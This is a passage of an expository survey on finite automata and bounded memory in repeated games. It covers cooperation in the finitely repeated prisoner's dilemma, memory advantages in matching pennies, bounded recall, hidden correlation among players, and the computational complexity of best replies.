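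A cap of 99 states is also very tight. Seven bits of memory allow 128 states, so a player under this cap has less than seven bits. The example therefore applies only to players with almost no memory or to very long games. Most players who know that a game lasts 100 rounds can count them, on paper if necessary, so the more important case is when the machines have more states than the game has rounds.

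Even when the cap helps, it does not force anyone to cooperate because, whatever the cap is, always defecting is still the best reply to a player who always defects.

### Passwords that fill up memory

If each player's machine can have at least as many states as there are rounds, the players cannot sustain any cooperation when each picks one machine with certainty. In a 100-round game, a machine with 100 states can carry out any fixed list of 100 actions, so one of the players can gain by defecting from the last cooperative round onwards, just as he could without a cap. The players can cooperate only if they choose their machines at random.

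In Neyman's solution, the players open with a long string of actions that serves as a password, and they can continue to cooperate only if they keep track of it. This takes up so many states that too few remain for counting to the end of the game.

Yannakakis and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On complexity as bounded rationality*, used passwords that they called business cards. The course slides in the University of Illinois' *Rationality and Complexity* outline the procedure:

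1. Each player has a card, a string of d letters that are each C or D, which he chooses at random. He plays it in the first d rounds.
2. The players use the next d rounds to even out their scores, since a card full of Ds earns more than a card full of Cs.
3. They cooperate for a fixed number of rounds.
4. They recite a combination of the two cards, and then go back to step 3 until the game ends.

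If either player departs from this, the other defects in every remaining round.

With the payoffs used here, the players can even out their scores by also playing the opposite of each letter on their own cards. Each player gets 3 and 1 where the two cards have the same letter, and 4 and 0 where they differ, so the total for each letter and its opposite is always 4. The recited string can have a D wherever the cards differ and a C wherever they agree. Both players then recite the same letters at the same time, so neither gets ahead, but each has to remember the other's card to know what to play.

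A player knows his own card when he chooses his machine, but he must be ready for any of the 2^d cards his opponent might have. During the cooperative rounds the opponent plays only C, which reveals nothing about his card. The machine must therefore be in a different state for each possible card. It also needs a different state for each round of the cycle, or it would not start reciting on time.

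Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, the cards have five letters, and each cycle consists of 45 cooperative rounds and 5 rounds of reciting. There are 32 possible cards, so the cycle takes 32 × 50 = 1,600 states. The first ten rounds and the punishment take another 192, for a total of 1,792. If that is the cap, a machine could count to 1,000 if it did nothing else. But a player who wanted to count to the end for even one of his opponent's 32 possible cards would need about 940 extra states, and he could not free that many without forgetting other cards.

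Each card he forgets has a 1 in 32 chance of being his opponent's. If it is, he fails the first recital and then gets 1 point per round instead of about 2.9 for more than 900 rounds. He therefore loses more than 50 points on average by forgetting one card, and gains at most 1 by defecting in the last round. Players who follow the procedure average about 2.9 points per round, and lose a little only in the opening and the recitals.

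A higher cap requires longer cards, because the cards have to fill memory that the players could otherwise use for counting. With a cap of several thousand states, the same five-letter cards would leave enough memory to count.

The players spell out their cards with the game's own actions, including D, so reciting lowers their payoffs. Zemel (1989), in *Small talk and cooperation*, added a separate channel for messages that do not affect payoffs. A player still needs states to give the right replies, and cannot use those states to count rounds.

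Halpern and Pass object that these equilibria need large, intricate machines. In *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008), they obtain cooperation in games of known length from plain tit for tat, by reducing players' payoffs for using memory. Their objection is serious if the theorem is meant to explain human behaviour. Golbeck argues that the predicted outcome resembles the long periods of cooperation that experimenters observe, but the theorem's machines cooperate by exchanging and reciting random strings, which people in a laboratory don't have to do.

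Mor and Rosenschein, in *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, make a different objection. They argue that cooperation in most automaton models comes from "exhausting" the machine with a pattern so complex that following it takes all its computational power, and that such a pattern would collapse in the presence of noise. In the example above, a single misread letter on a card can make the next recital fail, and the players then defect for the rest of the game. If one action in a hundred went wrong, a mistake would be likely within the first cycle or two. The players could make the procedure less fragile by agreeing to overlook an occasional wrong letter, but each could then forget part of the card and use those states for counting.

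Mor and Rosenschein propose to limit time instead. Their game lasts a fixed number of clock ticks. If only one player moves in a tick, both get nothing, and if neither moves, both get slightly less than nothing. Each comparison takes a player at least one tick. A player using Grim needs one comparison per round, to check whether the opponent has cooperated, and can move in every tick. A player who also checks whether the end has come needs a second comparison, so he misses a move, and his opponent treats this as a defection. By Mor and Rosenschein's formula, he then gets at most 295 over 100 ticks, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout.

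This equilibrium needs only a very simple machine, though grim does not forgive mistakes either. It also requires that players cannot prepare a separate strategy for every possible game length, because they could then select the right one at the start and would not need to count.

### How much memory brings defection back

Neyman's 1985 result holds for a wide range of caps. For any whole number k, if the game has enough rounds, T, and both caps lie between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is an equilibrium in randomly chosen machines whose average payoffs are within 1/k of the mutual-cooperation payoff. With k = 10, each player averages at least 2.9 per round. If a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, the caps in a game of that length could be anything from 4 states to 10^60.

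Yannakakis and Papadimitriou went further by allowing caps that grow exponentially with the number of rounds, as long as they grow slowly enough. As Tillett states the result in *Bounded Rationality in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, there is an equilibrium in which each player gets an average payoff of at least 3 − ε if at least one player's cap is below 2^(cn), where n is the number of rounds and c = ε/(6(1 + ε)). The other player may have any amount of memory.

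They also found, as the survey *Computer Science and Game Theory* reports, that if both players have at least 2^(n−1) states, the only equilibrium is for both to defect in every round. A machine of this size can play any strategy, so backward induction works as usual. The machine can have one state for each sequence of actions that the opponent might have played before any round except the last, which makes 2^(n−1) − 1 states. It needs at most one more for the last round, where it only has to play C or D and can reuse any earlier state with the right action.

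| Rounds | Average of at least 2.9 possible if one cap is below | Only defection if both caps are at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 states | 6 × 10^29 states |
| 1,000 | 36,000 states | 5 × 10^300 states |
| 10,000 | 4 × 10^45 states | 10^3010 states |

For 100 rounds the first threshold is useless, because simple counting already supports full cooperation when both caps are as high as 99. For 10,000 rounds it allows more states than any physical machine with a separate part for each state could have. Neither result settles whether the players can average 2.9 when the caps fall in the wide range between the two thresholds.

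The thresholds are easier to interpret in bits. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so a machine with 2^(n−1) states has n − 1 bits, enough to record every action the opponent takes before the last round. The condition for an average of 3 − ε is that one player has less than one bit for every 6 + 6/ε rounds. For an average of 2.9, that is less than one bit for every 66 rounds. A player can therefore meet the condition and still have enough memory to count the rounds, as long as that memory is small compared with a full record of the game.

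*Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, which Neyman published in 1998, extends the result from cooperation to a whole set of payoffs and from the prisoner's dilemma to every two-player game. It considers a sequence of repeated games indexed by n and has two conditions:

- The number of rounds and both caps are at least n.
- At least one of the caps is subexponential in n, meaning that it grows more slowly than any exponential function of n.

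Any fixed power of n is subexponential, and so is 2^√n, which is about 10^30 when n is 10,000. Under these conditions, the set of equilibrium payoffs approaches the set of all feasible payoffs that give each player at least his minimax value. In the prisoner's dilemma, this limit is the quadrilateral of payoffs that the folk theorem allows in the infinitely repeated game.

The theorem therefore removes the effect of a known last round, but like the folk theorem it is imprecise, because it allows permanent defection and very unequal divisions as well as cooperation.

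Neyman had proved a version in his survey that also requires the larger cap to be subexponential in both the number of rounds and the smaller cap. The second requirement is for games like matching pennies, in which a punishment works only if the opponent cannot predict it. Predictability does not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, because the punishment is to defect.

Another condition in the survey is that some feasible outcome gives the player with the smaller cap strictly more than his minimax value. Neyman shows why this condition is needed with a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column.

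| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

Player 1 can always get 1 by playing Bottom, and he can never get more. Playing Top and Right in every round would give player 2 an average of 3 and still give player 1 his 1. But if player 2 has enough memory to recognise the last round in which player 1 plays Top, he will switch to Left in that round and leave player 1 with 0. Player 1 cannot make up this loss in other rounds, so he plays Bottom throughout and the players get 1 each. The 98-state player in the earlier example could accept a defection in round 100 because he had gained so much from the first 99 rounds.

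Other work suggests that these results do not depend much on the details of the machine. Neyman thinks his equilibrium, unlike the one between two tit-for-tat machines with 99 states, would survive if the machines could toss coins during play. Hernandez and Urbano (2008), in *Codification schemes and finite automata*, used coding theory, the study of efficient ways to write messages, to improve the bounds on machine size in Neyman's 1998 proof. As Muhammad and Joseph recount, Megiddo and Wigderson obtained cooperation with Turing machines of restricted size. In *Perceptron versus automaton in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2010), one player uses an automaton and the other a perceptron, a device that adds up weighted inputs and acts according to whether the total passes a threshold. Each kind of machine can play some strategies that the other cannot. When their complexity is limited,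 cooperation in almost every round is again an equilibrium outcome.

Neyman responds to doubts about realism by pointing out that his players are otherwise standard. They strictly maximize their payoffs, they know the game and its length, and the caps on their memory can be enormous. In 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson had explained cooperation in games of known length by assuming that players were unsure what kind of opponent they faced, an assumption Neyman does not need. His response is a good answer to anyone who thinks that cooperation before a known last round must involve error or altruism, but it does not address the objection that the machines are too elaborate to describe what people do.

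Strict maximization is also a demanding assumption because the players have to find the best machine before play begins. Yannakakis and Papadimitriou studied how hard this is for games in general, when a computer program calculates the payoffs from descriptions of the two strategies. Deciding whether some reply to a given strategy reaches a given payoff can be as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether player 1 gets at least a given payoff in an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, can take exponential time, whether or not P equals NP.

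## Proofs about contests between players of unequal memory

Matching pennies shows most clearly how much extra memory a player needs to exploit his opponent, because a predictable player loses at it. Here the player with the larger automaton wins when the coins match, so he tries to predict his opponent's coin. If both players toss their coins, each averages 0. This is the value of the one-round game, the average that each player can guarantee whatever the other does.

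In these theorems, players choose their automata at random before the first round, but the automata cannot toss coins during play. Neyman points out that the question would otherwise be trivial, since a one-state machine that tossed a coin each round would average 0 against any opponent.

### A random cycle against a larger machine

Suppose the smaller player's machine has n states. Before play begins, he tosses a coin n times, and his machine then repeats those n results forever, whatever the opponent does. An opponent who remembered the first n rounds could predict every later move. But Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that the opponent gains almost nothing unless his machine is exponentially larger.

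The proof counts the larger machine's states, of which there are m.

1. Take any one of these states and suppose the machine is in it when a cycle begins. Each coin it then meets is a fresh toss that its earlier observations in the cycle do not help to predict, so it wins about half the rounds. The probability that it averages more than ε per round over the cycle is at most e^(−ε²n/2).
2. All that the machine retains from earlier cycles is which of its m states it is in. The probability that even one of the m states would average more than ε is therefore at most m × e^(−ε²n/2).
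3. If m is subexponential in n, this product approaches zero as n grows. The smaller player has then almost certainly drawn a cycle that defeats all m states, and he loses at most ε per round forever.

For a player with 1,000 states and an opponent with a million, the product is about 0.002 when ε is 0.2. With 10,000 states against 100 million, the probability is about the same with ε as low as 0.07. In both cases the opponent has the square of the player's number of states, and the opponent's advantage shrinks as the machines grow.

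The theorem holds for every two-player zero-sum game. It also implies that the folk theorem still holds in infinitely repeated two-player games with capped memory, as long as the larger cap is subexponential in the smaller, because each player can secure his usual minimax value.

A player who wants to be unpredictable can do without the random draw if he has the larger memory. Neyman shows that if n is large enough compared with m log m, some fixed cycle of n actions works almost as well as coin tosses against every machine with m states. Such a cycle resembles the pseudorandom sequences of cryptography, but the proof requires no hardness assumption.

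### Guessing the smaller machine

With exponentially more states, the larger player can win almost every round. Neyman describes a machine that does this using many blocks of n states, each containing a randomly drawn guess at n consecutive coins of the smaller player.

- The machine plays the guessed sides in order. After a wrong guess, it moves to the start of the next block.
- If all n guesses are right, it jumps back to a randomly chosen point in the same block and replays the block from there. It continues in this way until a guess fails.

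During n correct guesses, the smaller machine passes through a sequence of n + 1 states, including the last. Since it has only n distinct states, its final state must be one it was in earlier in the block. If the larger machine happens to jump back to that same point, both machines are back in an earlier joint position. The play since then repeats forever, and the larger player wins every round.

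A block succeeds with probability at least 1/(n2ⁿ), because the n coins are right with probability 1/2ⁿ and the jump is right with probability at least 1/n. A machine with 5n2ⁿ blocks therefore locks on with probability above 99 per cent. Against a 10-state player, the machine needs 51,200 blocks, or 512,000 states, and at most about 5 million rounds. Against a 100-state player, the same design needs 6 × 10³⁴ states.

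In matching pennies, then, 2.001ⁿ states are enough when n is large. If the smaller player has a actions instead of two, the number of states must grow like a slightly larger number than a, raised to the power n. (In the notation of the theorem, (log m)/n must stay above log a.)

Ben-Porath's machine is more systematic and much larger. It goes through a list of all n-state machines, playing the best reply to each until it loses a round. For n = 10 this takes about 10²⁵ states. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) reduced the number to 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n, for a single fixed machine that beats every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. This machine needs fewer states because it ignores how the opponent would react to winning, which does not matter if the opponent is going to lose every round from then on. Makarov also proved that about 2ⁿ states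 are necessary. The smaller player can choose among roughly 2ⁿ/n essentially different cycles of n coins, and a machine that beats them all needs a separate loop of at least n states for each.

### Between the two thresholds

Suppose the larger machine has about 2^(θn) states. Ben-Porath's theorem covers θ = 0, where the larger player wins nothing in the limit, and the guessing machine covers every θ above 1. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that for each θ between 0 and 1 the larger player's average approaches a limit, and that this limit changes continuously with θ except perhaps at one critical value.

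Neyman and Spencer (2008), in *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, ruled out a jump at θ = 1, the natural place for one, by showing that a player with 1.999ⁿ states wins nearly everything. They also found the exact threshold at which the player with more states can predict his opponent in every game with given numbers of actions. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the smaller of the two players' numbers of actions. The rest of the conjecture was still open when they wrote.

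Neyman reported in *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)* (2006) that the limit is known in one special case, where the smaller player's machine ignores its opponent's moves, as the random cycle does. The formula uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A coin that lands on one side with probability q has entropy H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂ (1−q), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. In matching pennies, the larger player correctly predicts a share q of the coins, where q is at least one half and H(q) = 1 − θ.

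| States of the larger machine | Coins predicted | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(n/100) | 56% | 0.12 |
| 2^(n/10) | 68% | 0.37 |
| 2^(n/2) | 89% | 0.78 |
| 2^(9n/10) | 99% | 0.97 |
| 2ⁿ | 100% | 1 |

A smaller player who can react to his opponent can do at least this well, so the table gives an upper bound on the larger player's payoff in the limit. Nobody had established whether reacting helps the smaller player.

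### The time needed to predict a machine

Even a player with unlimited memory needs time to work out how his opponent plays. Suppose he keeps a list of all n-state machines consistent with play so far, and always predicts the side that most of them would choose. Each mistake eliminates at least half the list. The list begins with n^(2n+1) × 2ⁿ machines, so against a 1,000-state machine he makes fewer than 21,000 mistakes, however long the game lasts.

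Neyman and Okada (2000) studied this contest between a restricted and an unrestricted player in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata*. The maximum number of mistakes the unrestricted player can make grows in proportion to n log n, so he wins nearly every round once the game is much longer than that. Neyman conjectured that the unrestricted player gains almost nothing if the game is much shorter.

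Neyman and Okada also proposed entropy as a measure of a strategy's complexity. Their strategic entropy is the number of bits of uncertainty about the course of play that a player can create by choosing a strategy at random, when the opponent knows the probabilities of each choice. A player who chooses among N machines can create at most log₂ N bits, which is about 21,000 for machines with 1,000 states. In matching pennies, an opponent wins at least 1 − h on average in a round that contains h bits of uncertainty. Over a million rounds, the 1,000-state player averages about 0.02 bits per round, so he loses about 0.98 per round to an unlimited opponent. The argument applies to any kind of machine, because it depends only on the number of available strategies.

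Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies AI agents that also learn from a finite list of candidate strategies and whose memory may be bounded. Each agent draws a hypothesis about its opponent from the list, which includes the opponent's true strategy, and replies optimally to that hypothesis. If play eventually reveals the true strategy or an equivalent one, and the game is outside a class that includes matching pennies, then play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game.

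### Players who recall only recent rounds

In 1988 Ehud Lehrer proved a counterpart of Ben-Porath's theorem for players with bounded recall. If one player recalls the last n rounds and his opponent recalls the last m, the opponent gains almost nothing as long as m is subexponential in n. This protects the first player much more than the result for automata does. In matching pennies a recall of m rounds corresponds to 4^m possible memories, so the opponent can have far more than exponentially many memory states and still gain almost nothing.

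In Neyman's version of the proof, the player draws a random cycle of coins much longer than either player's recall, for example m² rounds. The cycle is part of his strategy, so he only has to know his place in it. He can work this out from his own last n coins, because the same run of n coins almost never occurs twice in the cycle. If he recalls 300 rounds and his opponent recalls 1,000, the cycle has a million coins, and the probability that any run of 300 occurs twice is below 10⁻¹⁸. The counting argument then shows that his opponent almost certainly averages less than 0.1. The method works only if recall is defined to include a player's own actions.

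A long enough recall does win. A player who recalls n rounds makes the same choice whenever the last n rounds are the same, and there are at most 4ⁿ such sequences. His opponent can look up what he did the last time the current sequence occurred and predict that he will play the same coin again. Within any M rounds, each sequence can occur at most once without having occurred in the M rounds before it, so an opponent who recalls slightly more than M rounds has to guess at most 4ⁿ times in every M. Against a player who recalls five rounds, a recall of just over 100,000 is enough to predict about 99 per cent of the coins.

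In 1989, Robert Aumann and Sylvain Sorin studied bounded recall in games of common interest, where one outcome is better for both players than every other. Suppose both get 3 if they choose A, both get 1 if they choose B, and both get 0 if they choose differently. The folk theorem allows them to choose B forever. Aumann and Sorin assumed that each player sees a small chance that the other is following some bounded-recall strategy instead of maximizing his payoff. They proved that in every equilibrium without randomization, the players' average payoffs are then close to those of the best outcome. Forgetting helps because a player who tries A against an opponent with bounded recall may suffer for a while, but the opponent cannot punish him for it forever.

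### Prices that only one buyer can predict

Differences in recall also have a commercial use. Rubinstein illustrates this with a model he and Michele Piccione published in 2003. A seller offers a service every day to two buyers, who value it at 6 and 4. Each buyer pays 3 to reach the seller and learns the day's price only on arrival. A buyer makes the trip if his valuation is at least 3 plus the price he expects, and once there he buys if the price is no higher than his valuation. Everyone learns the price at the end of the day.

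With a constant price, the seller can charge 1 and sell to both buyers, for a profit of 2, or charge 3 and sell only to the buyer with the higher valuation, for a profit of 3. He can do better with a cycle of sixteen prices, where H stands for a high price of 5 and L for a low price of 1:

HHHHLHHLLHLHLLLL

The price sequence is a De Bruijn sequence of order 4, so each of the 16 possible runs of four prices occurs once per cycle, counting runs that continue into the next cycle. A buyer who recalls four prices therefore always knows the next one. Each run of three prices occurs twice, followed once by a 5 and once by a 1, so for a buyer who recalls only three prices, the next price is equally likely to be either.

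Let the buyer with the higher valuation recall three prices and the other buyer recall four. The first always expects an average price of 3, so he comes every day and buys whether the price is 5 or 1. The second comes only when the price will be 1. The seller earns 5 on half the days and 2 on the other half, for an average of 7/2.

The forgetful buyer breaks even, as he would at a constant price of 3, because he gains 2 on cheap days and loses 2 on expensive ones. The extra profit comes from the other buyer, who would not buy at all at a price of 3. But the scheme works only if the buyer with the higher valuation is the more forgetful one. If the two exchanged memories, the buyer with the higher valuation would come only on cheap days, the other would never come, and the seller would earn 1/2 a day. A buyer could also defeat the scheme by writing down one more price, so the scheme is more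 plausible for small purchases that nobody bothers to track.

### A limit that helps the limited player

Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that a player can gain from having less memory than his opponent. In their model, one player must use a finite automaton in which every state is reachable from every other, and his opponent has no limits. No early mistake against such a machine is permanent, so the unlimited player can experiment until he knows how the machine works and then play the best reply forever. No other strategy does better against any machine he might face.

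The limited player can take advantage of this by choosing a machine that does well when the opponent makes the best reply to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, he can use a machine that defects until the opponent has cooperated twice, cooperates once, and then starts again. An opponent who knows this can do no better than to cooperate twice and then defect, over and over, which gives him an average of 4/3 per round and the limited player 8/3. The opponent would like a fairer division, but if he held out for one by defecting, he would get only 1 per round, because the machine can't change its behaviour in response.

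This does not help in matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Gilboa and Samet proved that in a zero-sum game the unlimited player can hold any such automaton to the payoff of a player whose every move is known in advance.

### Coordination hidden from a stronger player

With three players, memory limits can also help two of them act together against the third. In a three-player version of matching pennies, player 3 loses 1 if all three coins show the same side and otherwise gets 0. If players 1 and 2 toss separate coins, all three match a quarter of the time, so player 3's minimax value is −1/4. If players 1 and 2 could secretly share one toss and always show the same side, player 3 would lose half the time. His correlated minimax value, the lowest payoff his opponents can hold him to by randomizing together in secret, is therefore −1/2.

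In a repeated game, players 1 and 2 cannot secretly coordinate against player 3 if everyone remembers everything. All the moves are public, so player 3 knows whatever the other two have learned from each other, and their next tosses are independent as far as he can tell. Memory limits make secret coordination possible. Suppose player 1 has 1,000 states and repeats a random cycle of 1,000 coin tosses. Player 2 has more than 2^1,000 states, records the first cycle, and then shows the same side as player 1 in every round. If player 3 has a million states, the counting argument shows that he cannot predict the cycle, and he almost certainly loses at least 0.4 per round. Neyman's survey uses this construction to show that differences in memory size can lower a player's minimax value.

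Bavly and Neyman (2014), in *Online concealed correlation and bounded rationality*, showed that players with little memory can conceal their coordination from an opponent with more memory, but they need helpers with even more memory to coordinate their actions during play. Encryption can also hide coordination, but it requires a hardness assumption that this result does not need.

Ron Peretz showed in *Correlation through bounded recall strategies* (2013) that the helper is unnecessary. In some games, two players can hold the third below his ordinary minimax value even when all three have the same recall. If players 1 and 2 each recall k rounds, they can repeat a cycle of 2k rounds in which their actions are coordinated but otherwise look random. An observer who recalls fewer than 2k rounds of their play has forgotten what they did at the same point in the previous cycle. Player 3 can try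 to get around this by using his own actions to record what he has seen, but the other players see those actions too.

*Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory* (Bavly and Peretz, 2019) shows how far extra recall protects player 3. If he recalls m rounds and the others at most k, the coordination they can hide from him is at most proportional to k/m, and his payoff is within a constant times √(k/m) of his ordinary minimax value. No fixed ratio of m to k is enough for every game, because Peretz had shown that for any ratio there is a game in which the hidden coordination is almost perfect. In three-player matching pennies, the simpler of Bavly and Peretz's two bounds guarantees that player 3 loses no more than 0.3 per round only if his recall is at least about 3,300 times as long as the others'. This may be far from what he actually needs, but it is still very different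 from the exponential advantage that a player needs to predict a single opponent.

### When coin tosses cannot replace memory

A player who can toss coins during play needs no memory in matching pennies, but he may need it in a stochastic game, where the players' actions also affect which game they play next. In the Big Match, a well-known example, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 in each round and player 1 tries to predict the choice, scoring a point if he is right. The first time player 1 predicts 1, his score for that round is repeated in every later round. In long games he can guarantee an average score close to 1/2 if he takes account of past play, but he cannot guarantee anything above 0 if he ignores it.

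The earliest strategies that achieved this needed memory states in proportion to the number of rounds. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman (2025) proved in *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* that in every two-player zero-sum stochastic game, with probability close to 1, a number of states proportional to log n is enough for n rounds, so squaring the number of rounds only doubles the number of states. Their strategy keeps a running score of how well the player is doing, but changes its memory state only occasionally and at random. Each state represents a score a fixed percentage higher than the last, so a few states cover a wide range. In the Big Match, a strategy that updates its memory by fixed rules rather than at random needs a number of states proportional to n.

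The new strategy works even if the opponent can see the player's current memory state. With only finitely many memory states, however, no strategy for player 1 in the Big Match guarantees him more than 0 if the memory is public. If the memory is private and he also knows the round number, he can secure almost 1/2. Hansen and colleagues point out that this matters for computer systems that keep backup copies. An opponent can exploit a strategy that depends on private memory by reading any one copy, so each backup adds risk. If the strategy is safe with public memory, backups make the system more secure, because it can use the memory state found in most copies, and an attacker would have to alter several of them.

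## Proofs about what a machine can compute about its opponent

In the theorems so far, players find the best machine without effort. The effort this search would take depends mainly on how the player describes his opponent. The search is easy if the description is a list of states, but if it is a computer program, the search may take longer than anyone could wait, and in an infinitely repeated game there may be a best reply that no program can play.

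### The best reply to one known automaton

Suppose a player knows which automaton his opponent will use. He can draw it as a graph with a point for each state and, from each point, an arrow for each action he could take. Each arrow leads to the opponent's next state and is labeled with the player's own payoff in that round. Playing the game then means following the arrows, and his long-run average payoff is the average of the labels along his path. Because the graph is finite, he can maximize this average by going to the reachable cycle with the highest average and staying there.

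For tit for tat the graph has two points and four arrows:

- In the C state, cooperating pays 3 and leads back to the C state.
- In the C state, defecting pays 4 and leads to the D state.
- In the D state, cooperating pays 0 and leads to the C state.
- In the D state, defecting pays 1 and leads back to the D state.

This gives three cycles. Cooperating forever averages 3, alternating between D and C averages 2, and defecting forever averages 1, so the best reply is to cooperate. With discounting, the player calculates a value for each state instead of comparing cycles. Against tit for tat, his best reply is to cooperate forever if δ is at least 1/3 and to defect forever if it is lower.

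The number of cycles can grow exponentially with the number of states, so listing them all is impractical for a large machine. A standard algorithm finds the best cycle without listing them all. The number of steps it takes is roughly proportional to the square of the number of states, or a few million steps for a machine with 1,000 states.

*K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games*, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, shows that when a game has a known length, the best reply to a strategy that looks back only k rounds may not be possible with any fixed amount of memory. For example, tit for tat looks back only one round, but the best reply to it has to count the rounds.

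### Several opponents, or one who randomizes

With several opponents, the graph needs a point for every combination of their states. Two ten-state machines have 100 combinations, and twenty such machines have 10²⁰. In *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, Gilboa (1988) proved that a player can find a best reply in polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but that the problem is hard if the number can grow.

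A single opponent poses a similar problem if he picks his automaton at random. Suppose he uses grim with probability 1 − p and otherwise cooperates unconditionally. The player cannot tell the two apart without defecting, and if he is facing grim, one defection ends cooperation for good. Defecting forever gives him an average payoff of 4p + (1 − p), which exceeds the 3 he would get by cooperating only if p is above 2/3. With more candidate automata, the player has to keep track of which state each would be in after every move he might make.

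Ben-Porath (1990), in *The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games*, proved that no polynomial-time method can, in general, find an automaton that is a best reply, or even check whether a given automaton is one. Both tasks can be done in polynomial time if the player knows in advance how many automata his opponent is choosing among.

Several of the equilibria described earlier depend on players who draw their machines from a large set. Such a player could trust a theorist's proof that his machine is a best reply, but might be unable to work it out himself.

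### Choosing a machine for the opponent to answer

A player may also announce his machine first and let the opponent find the best reply. Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, showed that this player can find the best machine to announce with a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the leader wants the follower to cooperate in every round while he defects as often as possible. But the follower must average at least 1, because he could get that much by always defecting. The leader can therefore cooperate in one round out of three and threaten to defect forever if the follower ever defects. The leader then averages 3⅔ and the follower exactly 1. Since this leaves the follower indifferent between complying and always defecting, a careful leader would cooperate slightly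 more often.

Zuo and Tang also consider a leader whose machine can record more history than the follower's. Such a leader can identify the follower's machine by brute force and exploit it.

Good commitments are harder to compute with more players. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (2022) shows that efficient algorithms can find nearly optimal commitments in two-player repeated games of known length. With three players, even closely approximating the leader's best payoff is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

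### Learning an unknown automaton

A player who does not know the opponent's machine has to experiment, and this can take a very long time even if the machine is small. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe an automaton with n states that defects until the player has played a particular sequence of n − 1 actions. It then cooperates for as long as he defects, which gives him a payoff of 4 per round. If he cooperates, it starts again.

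However a player searches, some sequence of n − 1 actions does not occur in the first 2ⁿ⁻¹ rounds. With 31 states, that is more than a billion rounds at a payoff of at most 1. More computing power would not shorten the search, because the machine's actions reveal nothing about the sequence until it is complete.

In matching pennies, by contrast, a polynomial-time player can learn to beat any automaton that does not toss coins, and he needs only a polynomial number of rounds. An opponent there cannot reward or punish him, because whichever side the opponent shows, the player can win by showing the same one. He therefore doesn't have to search for a better part of the machine. Fortnow and Whang's method works as follows:

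1. The player shows a fixed test sequence of coins and uses the opponent's replies to guess which state the machine is now in.
2. For each pattern of replies, he builds up a winning continuation, one coin at a time.
3. If a continuation that used to win now loses, two different states must have produced the same replies. He adds the continuation to the test sequence, which then distinguishes them. Against n states this happens at most n(n − 1)/2 times.
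4. Once a winning continuation is n² + 3n coins long, the machine must be going round a cycle, and the player repeats the winning coins for that cycle forever.

If he does not know n, he starts by assuming that it is 2 and doubles it whenever he meets a contradiction.

No method can guarantee the best payoff against every automaton in the prisoner's dilemma, however long the game, because some automata punish a single early action forever. Gilboa and Samet excluded such automata. Fortnow and Whang instead require only that the player eventually does as well as possible given what he has already done. They prove that one program does this against all finite automata, though it may need exponentially many rounds.

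### Best replies that no program can play

If the opponent is a Turing machine and the game has a known length, some Turing machine can play a best reply. According to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Megiddo and Wigderson observed that this is trivial, because there are finitely many sequences of actions and a program can contain the best one.

In an infinitely repeated game, a strategy may have no best reply. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) gives a simple example. In the prisoner's dilemma version, player 2 defects until player 1 first defects. If that happens in round t, player 2 then defects in every (t + 1)th round and cooperates in all the others. Player 1 can then average (4t + 1)/(t + 1) by defecting from then on, which is 2.5 if he first defects in round 1, 3.7 in round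 9 and 3.97 in round 99. He always does better by waiting one more round before he first defects, but he gets 0 if he never defects.

In other cases, a best reply exists but no program can play it. In 1994, Vicki Knoblauch found strategies of both kinds for the prisoner's dilemma with average payoffs. The proof numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is possible because programs are finite texts. In a version based on Dargaj and Simonsen's construction, player 2 asks a question in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. In round 2ᵗ, the question is what program t outputs when given its own number, t, as input. Player 1 answers by playing C for "zero" or D for "something else".

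Player 2 cannot check the answer at once, since program t may run for a long time or forever. Instead, he runs it for a few more steps in each later round. If it stops and player 1's answer was wrong, player 2 defects in every remaining round. Otherwise he cooperates, so if the program never stops, he accepts either answer.

Player 1 can average 4 by answering every question correctly and defecting in all the other rounds, because the questions are too rare to affect the average. A correct list of answers exists, but no program can produce it. If one could, someone could write a second program that looks up the answer for its input and does the opposite, outputting 1 if the answer is "zero" and 0 if it is "something else". This second program has a number too, and either answer to the question about it would be wrong. So every program playing against player 2 eventually makes a mistake, player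 2 eventually finds it, and the program's average falls to at most 1.

Fortnow and Whang strengthened Knoblauch's result. Permanent punishment has a drawback: after a mistake, a player is doing as well as he still can, so he passes the grace-period test. Their player 2 instead punishes repeatedly, each time for a limited period. He tests whether some program would have predicted player 1's action in certain rounds, and if so he defects for as many rounds as the game has lasted so far. If player 1 is himself a program, his own program always predicts him. His average payoff therefore repeatedly falls to 2.5 or less, while a player who could do the opposite of every such prediction would average 4. Player 2's strategy runs in polynomial time.

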